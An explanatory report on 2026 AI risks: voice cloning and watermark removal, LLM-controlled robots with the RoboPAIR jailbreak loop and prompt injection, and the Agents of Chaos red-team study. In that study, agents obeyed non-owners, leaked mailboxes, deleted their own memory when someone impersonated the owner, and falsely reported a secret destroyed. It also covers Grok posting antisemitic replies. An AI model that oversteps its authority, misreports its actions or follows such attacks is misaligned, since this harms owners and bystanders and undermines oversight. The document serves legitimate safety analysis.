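People struggle both to tell a cloned voice from the real speaker's and to tell whether a voice is artificial at all. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a study in which participants took clones for the real speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many other studies put accuracy between 60% and 80%, and both training and hearing one's native language help.

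Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, found a lower figure for the opening lines of scam calls. Their 22 participants classified 16 clips and were right 37.5% of the time, often with moderate or high confidence. Most listeners took pauses and filler words as signs of a human, but the researchers had written these into the scripts for both the human and synthetic voices. The result is tentative because the clips used only two synthetic voices and two human ones. If the two men reading a script happened to sound stilted, that alone could have pushed the score below chance.

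Even people who score well would have little protection. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 calls use a synthetic voice to commit fraud, and a listener correctly judges 70% of both the fraudulent and the honest calls. The listener would catch 7 of the 10 frauds but would also suspect 297 honest callers, so only about one suspicion in 43 would be right. Most people would soon stop acting on their suspicions. Hanging up and calling the bank on the number printed on the card works much better, because it doesn't depend on recognizing a synthetic voice.

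Suspicion doesn't always protect people. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people went along with scam calls after saying they had doubts. They also cite ViKing, an experimental system that connected a language model to speech software and a phone line. In controlled tests, it got sensitive information from a substantial share of the people it called.

### What changed in September 2026

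Until 10 September 2026, people used GPT-Live through ChatGPT. On that date OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to developers with support for telephone calls, so people who had never used ChatGPT could find themselves talking to it. Yelp, for example, uses it to answer calls to restaurants about bookings and food orders. Yelp's chief technology officer reports that callers now speak in fuller, more natural sentences.

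Phone agents already existed, so the release mainly made good ones easier to build and cheap to run in bulk. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, the model's page for developers, lists a price of five cents a minute and a limit of 500 simultaneous conversations for the largest customers. At that limit, a customer could make 10,000 three-minute calls an hour for $1,500, plus the cost of the phone lines and the text model behind the voice. A human call centre would need 500 people on the phone at once to match this. Being able to handle so many calls is useful to an airline during a storm, and it would also be useful to a fraudster.

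OpenAI has some control over such a customer because developers need a paid account, which the company can monitor and close. That makes GPT-Live-1 a poor choice for a criminal who can instead run an open model on a rented server, where no provider monitors its use.

The release also added voices in more accents, dialects and languages, and let businesses apply for custom voices through OpenAI's sales team. The announcement mentions eligibility and a request process but gives no rule on consent from the person whose voice the business wants to use.

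### Restricting the voices

GPT-Live speaks in nine preset voices in ChatGPT, and OpenAI has added safeguards against imitating real people. These limits work well against accidents, such as GPT-4o's unprompted imitation of a user during testing, and they stop casual attempts to make ChatGPT sound like a relative.

They don't affect other speech generators. Tang and Groh made their clones with Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial product which anyone can pay to use, and repeated part of the test with CosyVoice 2, which anyone can download. Scammers can also use a preset voice without imitating anyone. Bhatti and colleagues used stock voices for their scam clips.

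Custom voices need a consent check. A provider could ask the voice's owner to record a statement of permission and compare the recording with the sample used to create the voice. A good clone could read a fixed statement, so the wording should be unpredictable and the owner should say it live. Preset and consented voices are worth having because they keep a reputable service from becoming the easiest tool for impersonation, though they can't make impersonation rare while other tools remain available.

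### Telling people that the voice is artificial

A spoken notice at the start of a call that the person is talking to an AI is easy to give and lets them hang up or ask for a human. It probably also changes how people respond. Shi and colleagues cite several studies in which people found the same kind of supportive message less empathetic when it was labeled as coming from an AI. That reaction gives companies a reason to say the notice quickly or only once.

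Disclosure fails most obviously with fraudsters, who will leave the notice out. If honest companies always include it, people may start to assume that a caller who doesn't give one is human. Knowing that a caller is an AI also doesn't show people whom it works for, so "I'm an AI assistant from your bank" can be true about the AI and false about the bank. Lonely users already know they are talking to an AI, and the research on personhood suggests that this knowledge doesn't cancel the effect of the voice. Disclosure is best understood as a courtesy that honest businesses owe the people they call, though some laws also require it.

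### Watermarking the sound

An audio *watermark* is a pattern hidden in a recording that people can't hear but matching software can detect. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has put SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, into supported audio from ChatGPT Voice and its developer service. A public tool checks audio files for the watermark, and developers can build the same check into their own products.

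If the tool finds the watermark, that is strong evidence that the sound came from a participating company's system. If it finds none, the voice may be human or may come from a generator that adds no watermark. The easiest way for a criminal to defeat the scheme is to use such a generator.

Someone can also try to remove the watermark with a *neural codec*, a program that compresses speech into a compact code and then rebuilds it. The rebuilt speech sounds much the same, but its sound wave is newly generated and may no longer contain the hidden pattern. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that four established watermarks survive most ordinary distortion but do not reliably survive neural codecs. SynthID is not one of the four, and OpenAI's announcement gives no survival rates, so it is uncertain how well SynthID would survive. Many audio generators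 contain neural codecs, so a watermark could also be removed by accident.

Researchers are developing sturdier watermarks. The same paper describes one that is hidden in the codec's internal code. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) describes another, which was trained against two codecs and showed promising resistance to codecs not used in its training. Neither design would help with speech that has no watermark.

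A person on the phone also has no file to upload while a caller is demanding money, so a live check would have to run on the handset or in the phone network. For now, watermarks are more useful after the call, when a bank or the police could test a recording and, if they found the mark, ask the provider which account had produced the audio.

### What the microphone picks up

OpenAI suggests trying GPT-Live-1 in a coffee shop or on a city street, and says the model is better than its predecessor at focusing on the user when other people are talking nearby. But the system still receives those people's speech, even if it ignores it. Bystanders also can't assume that a full-duplex model has stopped listening when it starts to answer, because it can listen and speak at the same time.

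The account holder gives permission for a recording to be used. Before using recordings shared by users in its safety tests, OpenAI checked that those users hadn't since opted out and took steps to remove personal information. These steps are reasonable protections for the user, but the system card doesn't mention permission from anyone else whose voice was recorded. A friend who talks about an illness in the background has no setting for opting out and may not know that the microphone is on. It would also be hard to find the friend's words later, because the transcript doesn't separate them from the user's.

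When someone talks to a phone agent, the business that runs the line decides whether to keep the transcript. A notice at the start of the call can inform the person who answers, but a relative who joins in on speakerphone two minutes later won't hear it.

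## What changes when a model controls a robot?

A robot can hit, burn or trip people, as well as record them through a microphone without their consent. The model controlling it may be the same one that answers questions in a text box, but a wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, while a wrong movement takes effect at once. How engineers connect the model to the motors determines which existing safeguards still work.

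### Two ways to connect a model to motors

In one design, a language model plans the task and the robot has a set of ready-made movement skills, such as going to a place, picking something up and putting it down. The model calls these skills much as an office agent calls a calendar tool, and separate software works out how to move each joint. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, is a planner of this kind. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the model directed Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack.

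The other design uses a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, which takes in camera images, an instruction and readings from the robot's joints, and produces the motor commands itself. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a VLA that runs on the robot without an internet connection. Google DeepMind points out in the card that a model that outputs only movement carries little of the usual risk of harmful text. But such a model also can't refuse in words or explain what it is about to do, so a text filter can check only the instruction.

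Many current systems combine the two designs, with a planner that calls a VLA as one of its tools. In *VoLo* (2026), a research system for long tasks, the VLA moves the arm while a monitoring model checks the scene about every five seconds and decides whether to continue, start the next step or recover from a mistake. The planner can refuse a request, but the VLA acts without supervision between checks.

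| Safeguard | Planner with ready-made skills | VLA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The planner can decline the request, or decline to call the next skill | A filter in front of the VLA can reject the instruction, but there is no written plan to check |
| Speed or force limit | Acts inside the skill or in the motor controller beneath it | Acts in the motor controller, which caps or rejects the VLA's commands |
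| Emergency stop | Halts the motors, whatever skill the planner has called | Halts the motors, whatever the VLA commands |

### A mug of tea in both designs

Suppose a robot's owner says, "Put my tea on the low table," while a toddler is playing beside the table. The request would pass any text filter because its wording is harmless. But the toddler could reach the tea and be scalded, and the request mentions neither the child nor how hot the tea is.

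With a planner, the request goes through several steps:

1. The planner reads the sentence, looks at the camera image and drafts a plan: go to the counter, pick up the mug, go to the table, put the mug down.
2. If the planner connects the steam with the child, it can choose a high shelf instead or ask the owner. This is the best moment to prevent the accident, because nothing has moved yet.
3. If it misses the danger, it calls the skills one by one. The controller keeps the arm slow and the grip gentle.
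4. The planner gets another chance before it calls "put down", provided that it looks at the scene again.

A VLA receives the same sentence and image and starts moving. It may have learned from many recordings of people putting mugs on low tables, few of which probably included a toddler. Training could teach it to hesitate, but it produces no plan for the owner to inspect, and the owner can't tell whether it has noticed the child. The robot stays within its speed and force limits and gently puts the mug within the child's reach. An emergency stop would help only if a person or a sensor triggered it in time.

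A robot can also fail to carry out a good plan. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) collects the success rates that Google published for its newest VLA on Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. The robot picked up objects from a table in 68.4% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. In a failed attempt, the hand may only miss the object, but it could also spill a full mug.

### How much time is there to step in?

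Safety engineers calculate how far a robot must stay from people by adding the distances that the robot and a person would cover before the robot stops. They commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. A robot that moves at half a metre a second and takes 0.3 seconds to brake needs a gap of about 0.8 metres if a simple sensor detects the person in a tenth of a second. If a model takes a second to notice the person, the gap grows to about 2.7 metres. If the model checks only every five seconds, the gap could reach 11 metres, which is longer than most living rooms.

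*VoLo*'s monitor was not designed to prevent collisions, and the system holds the robot still when the model has to reason mid-task. Even so, a language model is a poor choice for the last safeguard against collisions. Utomo notes that the streaming version of Gemini Robotics ER 2 accepts at most one image a second. In that time, an adult could walk from well outside the robot's reach to within it.

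Bystanders also have no say in whether a robot is used around them. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Robotics ER*, requires developers to tell identifiable people that the robot may collect their data, and to keep them away until they consent. That is workable in a laboratory, but in a home the owner would have to stop a plumber at the door to ask for consent, and a toddler can't consent at all. The rule covers only personal data, so a visitor who agrees to appear on camera hasn't agreed to stand next to a moving robot arm.

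### Do models recognise physical danger?

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests this. The name refers to Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots had to obey three laws, beginning with a ban on harming humans. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version in March 2025. It also found that written rules of conduct, or "constitutions", could make models' judgements safer, and that automatically amending the rules could improve the results further.

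*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which starts from injury reports filed by American emergency departments. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. AI models turned the reports into written scenes and short videos, and also made images to test whether a model respects a particular robot's limits. Human raters supplied the correct answers. The researchers tested the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of September 2025.

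| Task | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury in a written scene | 319 scenes | 92.3% correct on average for the three leading models |
| Judge how a proposed action would change the danger | The same scenes | 74% correct for the top models |
| Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | 287 videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and within half a second in 56% of videos |
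| Point only to objects that the robot can handle safely | 164 images | Models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models had broad knowledge of danger but were much worse at applying it to what a robot sees and does. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. Smaller, faster models that could run on the robot itself generally did worse than large ones. In the tea example, a model like those tested could probably state that hot drinks scald children, but could still fail to detect the child in the picture or detect the child too late.

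The researchers removed scenes on which the human raters disagreed. That makes the scoring fair, but it leaves out the unclear situations that are common in a home, so the scores may make the models look better than they are. The weaknesses looked fixable, though. After further training that included just 200 examples with worked-out reasoning, one of Google's robotics models broke the stated limits less often than any of the major models.

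### The 2026 results

The next generation did much better. Utomo reproduced two safety scores from Google's July 2026 launch, one for following safety instructions and one for dealing with people at a distance of one metre:

| Model | Safety instructions | Human proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
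| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 was only a few months old, but it scored well below general-purpose models on both tests. A developer therefore can't assume that a robotics model is safer without checking that version's results.

A score of 93% is excellent for a planner but far too low for the only safeguard between a person and a heavy robot arm. If people approach a home robot 20 times a day and the model misjudges 7% of those approaches, it will make more than one mistake a day. Industrial safety functions must commonly average less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The comparison is rough because the benchmark may contain unusually hard cases, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

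Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The planner's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. That seems to include a household robot carrying boiling water.

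Google also released ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for systems that combine a planner with a VLA. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a human when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). These are more useful to measure than general knowledge of injuries. In the tea example, it would be enough for the planner to ask, "Where should I put this, with the little one around?"

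### How well can models run a robot?

A robot can be dangerous because its model is incompetent, even if the model would refuse every harmful request. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tested language models as planners, without a VLA, on household errands that require some practical sense. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had most trouble with planning a route over several steps and with social understanding, which a robot needs in order to notice, for example, that someone has sat down where it was about to put the tea. Extra training for robotics didn't raise their scores. The results date from October 2025, so they are a poor guide to the best planners of late 2026.

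A model can also write the program that controls a robot. Anthropic studied this approach in *Project Fetch* (2025), a one-day experiment with eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts. The organisers randomly split them into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Each team's task was to make a four-legged "robodog" fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own software and finally without human steering.

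The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. The Claude team took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, which the other team couldn't do until the organisers gave it a hint. With only two teams and one day, the experiment was too small to estimate the advantage precisely, and staff who used Claude every day may have struggled more without it than other people would.

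The experiment also produced a near miss. The Claude team told its robot to walk forward at one metre a second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot headed for people who had given it no instructions and weren't expecting it. An organiser grabbed it and switched it off before it did any damage. Anthropic blames human arithmetic. A sensor that stopped the robot in front of obstacles would have caught the mistake, but refusal training would not, because there is nothing wrong with asking a robot to walk five metres.

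In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reran most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. The model took under 10 minutes, averaged over three trials, to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without it 361. But Claude still couldn't reliably bring back the ball, which takes constant small corrections as the ball rolls. It could quickly take control of an unfamiliar robot but couldn't move it very precisely, which is a safety concern near people.

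There is another gap in supervision when a model controls a robot by writing a program for it. The robot may run the program without calling the model again, in which case the model can refuse only before it finishes the code. After that, the only safeguards are the controller's limits and the stop button.

### The robots that researchers talked into dangerous acts

In October 2024, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* showed how easily an attacker could get past a robot's refusals. To *jailbreak* a model is to word a request so that the model does something it was trained to refuse. The paper's method, RoboPAIR, automates this. One model writes a prompt, the robot's model answers, and a third model scores the answer from one to ten. The first model uses the score to write a better prompt, and the cycle repeats. RoboPAIR also checks that the robot could carry out the answer.

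The researchers tested RoboPAIR on a self-driving model from Nvidia, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner and a Unitree robot dog that used GPT-3.5. The attack often succeeded in every attempt. These were 2024 models with few safeguards around them, so the results don't show how often the attack would work today.

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that a model may refuse a command in words and still produce the instructions that make the robot carry it out. This weakness is worth testing for, but a provider that checks only the reply would count the refusal as a success. The test has to check the skill call or motor command that moves the robot. The survey also notes that the strongest attacks need a lot of computing and considerable access to the target, which makes a locked-down home robot harder to attack than a shop robot that takes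 requests from anyone. An attacker may also be able to use prompt injection, by putting instructions on a sign or speaking them near the robot.

A later defence, RoboGuard (Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025), uses a separate, protected model to turn general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's current surroundings. A logic program then checks the robot's plan against those rules and corrects any violations. In tests under attack, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, and safe plans worked as well as before.

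RoboGuard checks a robot's plan, so it suits robots with a planner. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of robot systems, lists defences that act at other points. SafeGate screens the request and then monitors the task while it runs. CORE marks unsafe regions in the camera's view and filters the commands sent to the motors. This approach could also work with a VLA.

### Can force limits and stops contain the problem?

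Some engineers hold that a robot can be safe whatever its model outputs. Industrial robotics has worked this way for decades. Its standards, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO/TS 15066 for robots that share a workspace with people, rely on keeping people at a distance, limiting speed and force, and building stops that rarely fail. None of these measures interprets language, so a prompt can't persuade them to stop working. They also don't depend on how capable the model is, which is a considerable advantage when models change every few months.

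The incidents of 2026 mostly support this view. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, a Romanian news report, describes a humanoid in China that kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He avoided a second kick and wasn't hurt. In Saratov, Russia, a customer in an electronics shop pushed a humanoid, which then moved towards him and made kicking motions until staff stopped it. The video doesn't show whether the robot reacted to the push by itself, followed a programmed routine or was remotely controlled, but the cause makes little difference to the person in front of it. A dependable stop control would have helped in each case, provided that it wasn't only on a remote that the robot could knock out of the operator's hand.

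A humanoid is harder to stop safely than a robot arm bolted to a bench. The arm can just lose power, but a humanoid that loses power while standing falls over, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes one solution from Agility Robotics, whose latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes around the corner, so it has a much shorter distance to fall. That makes sense in a warehouse, where people and robots can mostly keep apart, but a kitchen robot that knelt whenever somebody came in couldn't do tasks such as handing someone a cup.

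The argument for judgement about meaning is that some harms involve no force. A limit on how hard a robot may press on someone's arm doesn't stop it from handing them a mug of bleach instead of tea. A robot could stay within limits on speed, force and distance from other people and still give a child the wrong pill. Separation also can't be the main protection for a home robot that has to come close to people, for example to help someone out of a chair.

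Force limits and stops should handle collisions, because they are faster and far more reliable than any model. They can't recognise when an object is dangerous in a particular setting, so the robot needs a model or a person to do that. Google DeepMind recommends using all of these layers for its On-Device model, with a reasoning model to judge the situation, low-level controllers for balance, force and collision-free movement, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The layers help only if they are independent. If a planner can raise the speed limit or switch off the proximity sensor, those physical safeguards depend on the planner's judgement.

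Designers can also turn some judgements into physical rules. A temperature sensor in the gripper could stop a robot from carrying anything hot, without any model having to recognise steam. That would prevent the accident with the tea, but it would also stop the robot from carrying hot drinks for an owner with a tremor, who might have bought it for that purpose. In homes with small children, the restriction seems worthwhile until models are much more reliable on live video.

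*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as collisions, while fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or social effects. It also found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology.

### Remote operators who can see into the home

Some companies use people where a robot's judgement falls short. 1X sells a humanoid home robot called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. According to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, an article by a product liability lawyer, NEO works by itself roughly 60 to 70% of the time. The rest of the time, a human operator in California controls it through a virtual-reality headset and can see into the buyer's home.

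Human operators are useful because they still control robots better than models do. In Google's tests of Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner scored 74% when a human operator carried out its instructions and 60% when a vision-language-action model (VLA) did, according to Utomo. An operator would also be likely to notice a toddler next to a low table. But the operator can see medicine on the counter, letters on the desk and anyone who walks past partly dressed. People have less control over what an operator sees than over what a provider can read in a chat, where they choose what to type.

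When 1X began taking orders in October 2025, it said an operator could connect only with the owner's approval, software could blur people in the picture, and owners could mark rooms as off limits. These protections are sensible but mainly serve the owner. A guest or a cleaner doesn't have the app and may not realise that a person is looking through the robot's cameras. A light that comes on whenever an operator is connected would at least alert them, if somebody had explained what it meant.

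A remote operator also depends on the connection. Mint's *All alone with a robot* describes how a humanoid robot lost its remote link during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing, collapsed on its back and kept jerking. Staff had to pin it down to switch it off. The columnist argues for a physical off switch, since a robot may not obey a voice command and an app takes time to reach. The Beijing failure suggests that the switch should also work from a distance, because an owner may be alone with a thrashing 70-kilogram robot.

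## What happens when strangers can message the model?

Anyone who finds a model's Discord account or phone number can send it a request, and the model often has only a name to identify the sender. By contrast, the operator who steers a home robot through a headset works for the company that sold it and connects only after the owner agrees.

### Names, accounts and people

Discord is a chat service divided into "servers", communities with their own channels. Every Discord account has a display name, which the user can change in seconds to almost anything, including the name of someone else in the conversation. It also has a user ID, a long number that Discord assigns and the user can't change. Email and telephones are less reliable for identifying people. An email sender can enter any name, and can also forge the address unless the receiving mail server checks it. A caller can fake the number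 that appears on a phone.

Senders can choose their displayed names, so a name doesn't prove who sent a message. A gateway verifies an identity by comparing something the sender can't choose, such as the user ID, with a record the owner made earlier. This verifies the account but not the person using it. A child with a parent's unlocked phone can write from the parent's account, so an owner may want to require a second proof, such as a code from another device, before the agent deletes files or moves money.

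The model can't make this comparison unless the gateway gives it the ID. If it reads only that "Chris" wants the system shut down, it can judge only by the name and writing style, and a stranger can copy both.

### Why a helpful model has trouble ranking people

Developers train chat models largely on one-on-one conversations. The model learns to do what the user asks unless the request is harmful, and it judges harm mostly from the request itself. But the wording doesn't show whether the sender has the right to ask. If a stranger writes "List yesterday's emails" and the model complies, it breaches the owner's privacy, though the same request would be harmless coming from the owner.

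Developers teach models that standing instructions from whoever built the product outrank messages from the user. In a shared channel, however, the owner and the stranger both write as users, so this ranking doesn't separate them. The standing instructions can name the owner, but the model then has to check the label on every message to see who sent it, while the stranger offers plausible reasons for an exception.

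*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) argues that current agents lack a "stakeholder model", a clear representation of whom they serve, who else is talking to them, whom their actions might affect and what they owe each of these people. In the paper's tests, agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. The paper treats this as a structural weakness because instructions and information reach the model in the same stream of text.

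The argument is persuasive about the model but less so about the whole system, because a gateway can check a user ID with ordinary code and block a stranger's command regardless of the model's output.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In February 2026, the team connected six OpenClaw agents to Discord and email. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a memory that lasted between conversations and its own virtual machine, separate from anyone's personal computer. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

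Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents, and the organisers encouraged them to break things. The team found at least ten significant security breaches. Its report has eleven case studies of things that went wrong or problems that could spread, and five more in which an attack failed or the agents became more cautious.

### The agent that disabled its own email

Natalie Shapira asked Ash, an agent she did not own, to keep secret a made-up password she had emailed it. Ash agreed, but then posted in a public Discord channel that it would reply "silently via email only", which revealed that there was a secret.

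Shapira asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered partial workarounds, which she rejected. When she kept pressing, Ash said it could reset its entire email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, then approved again when Ash asked her to confirm.

Ash then wiped its local mail client, lost access to its email and reported that the secret was gone. But its owner, Chris, could still see the message on Proton's website, because the reset affected only the agent's machine. He had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

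Ash followed a common safeguard by asking for confirmation before a destructive action, but it asked the stranger who wanted the action rather than Chris, the only person with the authority to approve it. The false report made matters worse, because an owner who believed it would have thought the password no longer existed anywhere.

### Requests that looked harmless

Another researcher, Aditya, got private emails out of two agents without any technical trick. The team had planted a fictional owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details in Jarvis's mailbox. Jarvis refused when Aditya asked directly for the Social Security number, but when he asked for the emails, it handed them over with nothing removed.

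He complained to Ash about a lost message, accused the agent of breaching his privacy and said time was running out. He then asked for a table of recent emails to help him find what he needed faster. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails.

The agents running on Claude had similar trouble. Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files for a person who was not their owner and who gave no clear reason for the requests. When Aditya asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Andy, Doug became suspicious and refused, but it gave out Andy's private email address during the exchange.

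These agents could recognise a request that openly asked for sensitive information, but not an ordinary-looking request that would reveal the same information. A filter that looks for alarming words would have the same problem. A rule that only the owner may read the mailbox would have stopped both leaks, because it doesn't depend on anyone judging whether a request sounds suspicious.

Strangers could also use up the owner's resources or change how an agent behaved later:

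| What a non-owner did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asked Doug and Mira to remember every conversation, then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes | The agents' memory files kept growing without the owner's knowledge, and the email server stopped working after the tenth email |
| Told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages | They talked for about an hour at their owner's expense, and Flux set up a job to check for new messages indefinitely |
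| Persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" stored in an online document that the stranger could edit | Ash refused about half the time but eventually obeyed every planted rule after rewording, removed people from the Discord server and shared the document with another agent |

### Posing as the owner

In the impersonation case, a researcher using their own name first asked Ash for sensitive information. Ash treated the request as suspicious and said that such requests should go through Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the user ID hadn't changed and refused.

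Next, the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash, still using the name "Chris". Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation, where it had been suspicious, and it accepted the name and a convincing tone as proof that it was talking to its owner. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, personality, tool settings and records of people. It also changed its own name and gave the researcher administrative control.

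Nothing forced the model to check the ID, so the check it made in the first channel didn't carry over to the second. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions. That would help, but the model could still overlook the ID or accept an excuse for a mismatch. It would be safer for the gateway to compare the IDs before every privileged action. This takes almost no effort on Discord but is harder for an agent that also answers email and phone calls, because the owner needs a dependable identifier on each channel.

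Several researchers had tried to pose as the owner and failed before one of them found the private-channel route. An agent open to strangers has to withstand every attempt, since an attacker needs only one success. If 20 strangers each try a trick once, and each try independently has a 1 in 20 chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

### When the agents resisted

Two agents, Doug and Mira, received an email from a researcher, Gabriele, who claimed to be their owner, Andy. He wrote that an impostor had stolen Andy's Discord and email accounts, and asked them to stop listening to the "fake Andy". Both refused. Mira pointed to the urgency, the appeal to authority and the request to distrust established contacts, which are typical of manipulation. When Gabriele offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof, Doug replied that the sender controlled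 those methods.

The agents had reached the right answer, but they checked it badly. They asked Andy's Discord account whether it was still Andy and accepted the reply as proof, though a thief in control of the account would have given the same reply. They also gave an owner who really was locked out no way to regain the agents' trust. An owner can prepare for this by setting up a recovery method outside Discord.

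The agents were better at resisting several cruder attacks. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Another rejected more than 14 variations on fake configuration commands and tags meant to switch off its safety rules. Jarvis, which had given away the contents of the mailbox, refused to alter the stored emails.

In this study, at least, requests that looked like attacks often failed, while polite requests from someone with a plausible project often worked. Safety training probably includes many examples of obvious attacks, but few of them would teach a model that an ordinary request can be wrong because of who made it.

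### How much does the study prove?

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, changed their approach when it failed and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. They also studied only six agents. Most of the destructive cases involved Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, but that doesn't show that Kimi K2.5 is less safe than Claude, because the researchers didn't give each model the same tests.

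The setup was also unusually permissive. The agents had unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator rights, and no limits on their tools. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice, which is that agents are not meant for groups of users and that owners should keep untrusted people out of channels such as Discord.

The study is most useful as a warning about giving an agent that answers customers the same permissions as a private assistant. An OpenClaw owner could reasonably object that the study tested the product in a way its makers warn against, which is a good defence of OpenClaw for private use. That defence doesn't help a business whose agent answers customers, because the agent has to accept messages from strangers.

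Evidence from ordinary users is also incomplete. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 security-tagged reports on GitHub. The researchers closely studied 162 of the posts and 180 of the GitHub reports and found 521 examples of software weaknesses. People outside the laboratory clearly run into security problems with OpenClaw. But these examples cover weaknesses of every kind, and people are more likely to post about problems than about normal use, so the examples can't show how often strangers' messages cause failures.

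### Grok and the public reply

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and has its own account on the social network X. Anyone on X can tag it in a conversation, and it replies in public. The company that owned it had full control over the model, the account and the platform, so a user could cause trouble just by getting an offensive answer, without stealing an email or posing as an administrator.

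On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the replies contained Nazi references that users hadn't asked for. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening, and Elon Musk wrote the next day that the chatbot had been too compliant with users' prompts.

xAI later gave a more detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. A code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions, which remained live for 16 hours. By testing the instructions separately, xAI traced the problem to three passages. They told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and context of a post, and to reply like an engaging human. Together, the company said, they led Grok to follow the views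 in a thread even when those views were hateful.

In a private chat, an instruction to match the user's tone would mostly affect that user. On X, a few extremists can set the tone of a thread, and everyone else sees the model's reply. An instruction that seems harmless in a private chat may therefore need new tests before a public account uses it.

The old code may not be the whole explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend xAI had added a public instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company had therefore deliberately moved the chatbot in a similar direction just before the accident. xAI blamed different lines, but outsiders couldn't repeat its tests on the private system.

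xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and published the new standing instructions on GitHub. It had made similar promises in May 2025, after Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company then promised extra checks on code changes, constant monitoring and publication of the instructions. Publishing instructions lets outsiders spot a bad line, but it didn't prevent a different piece of code from adding others two months later.

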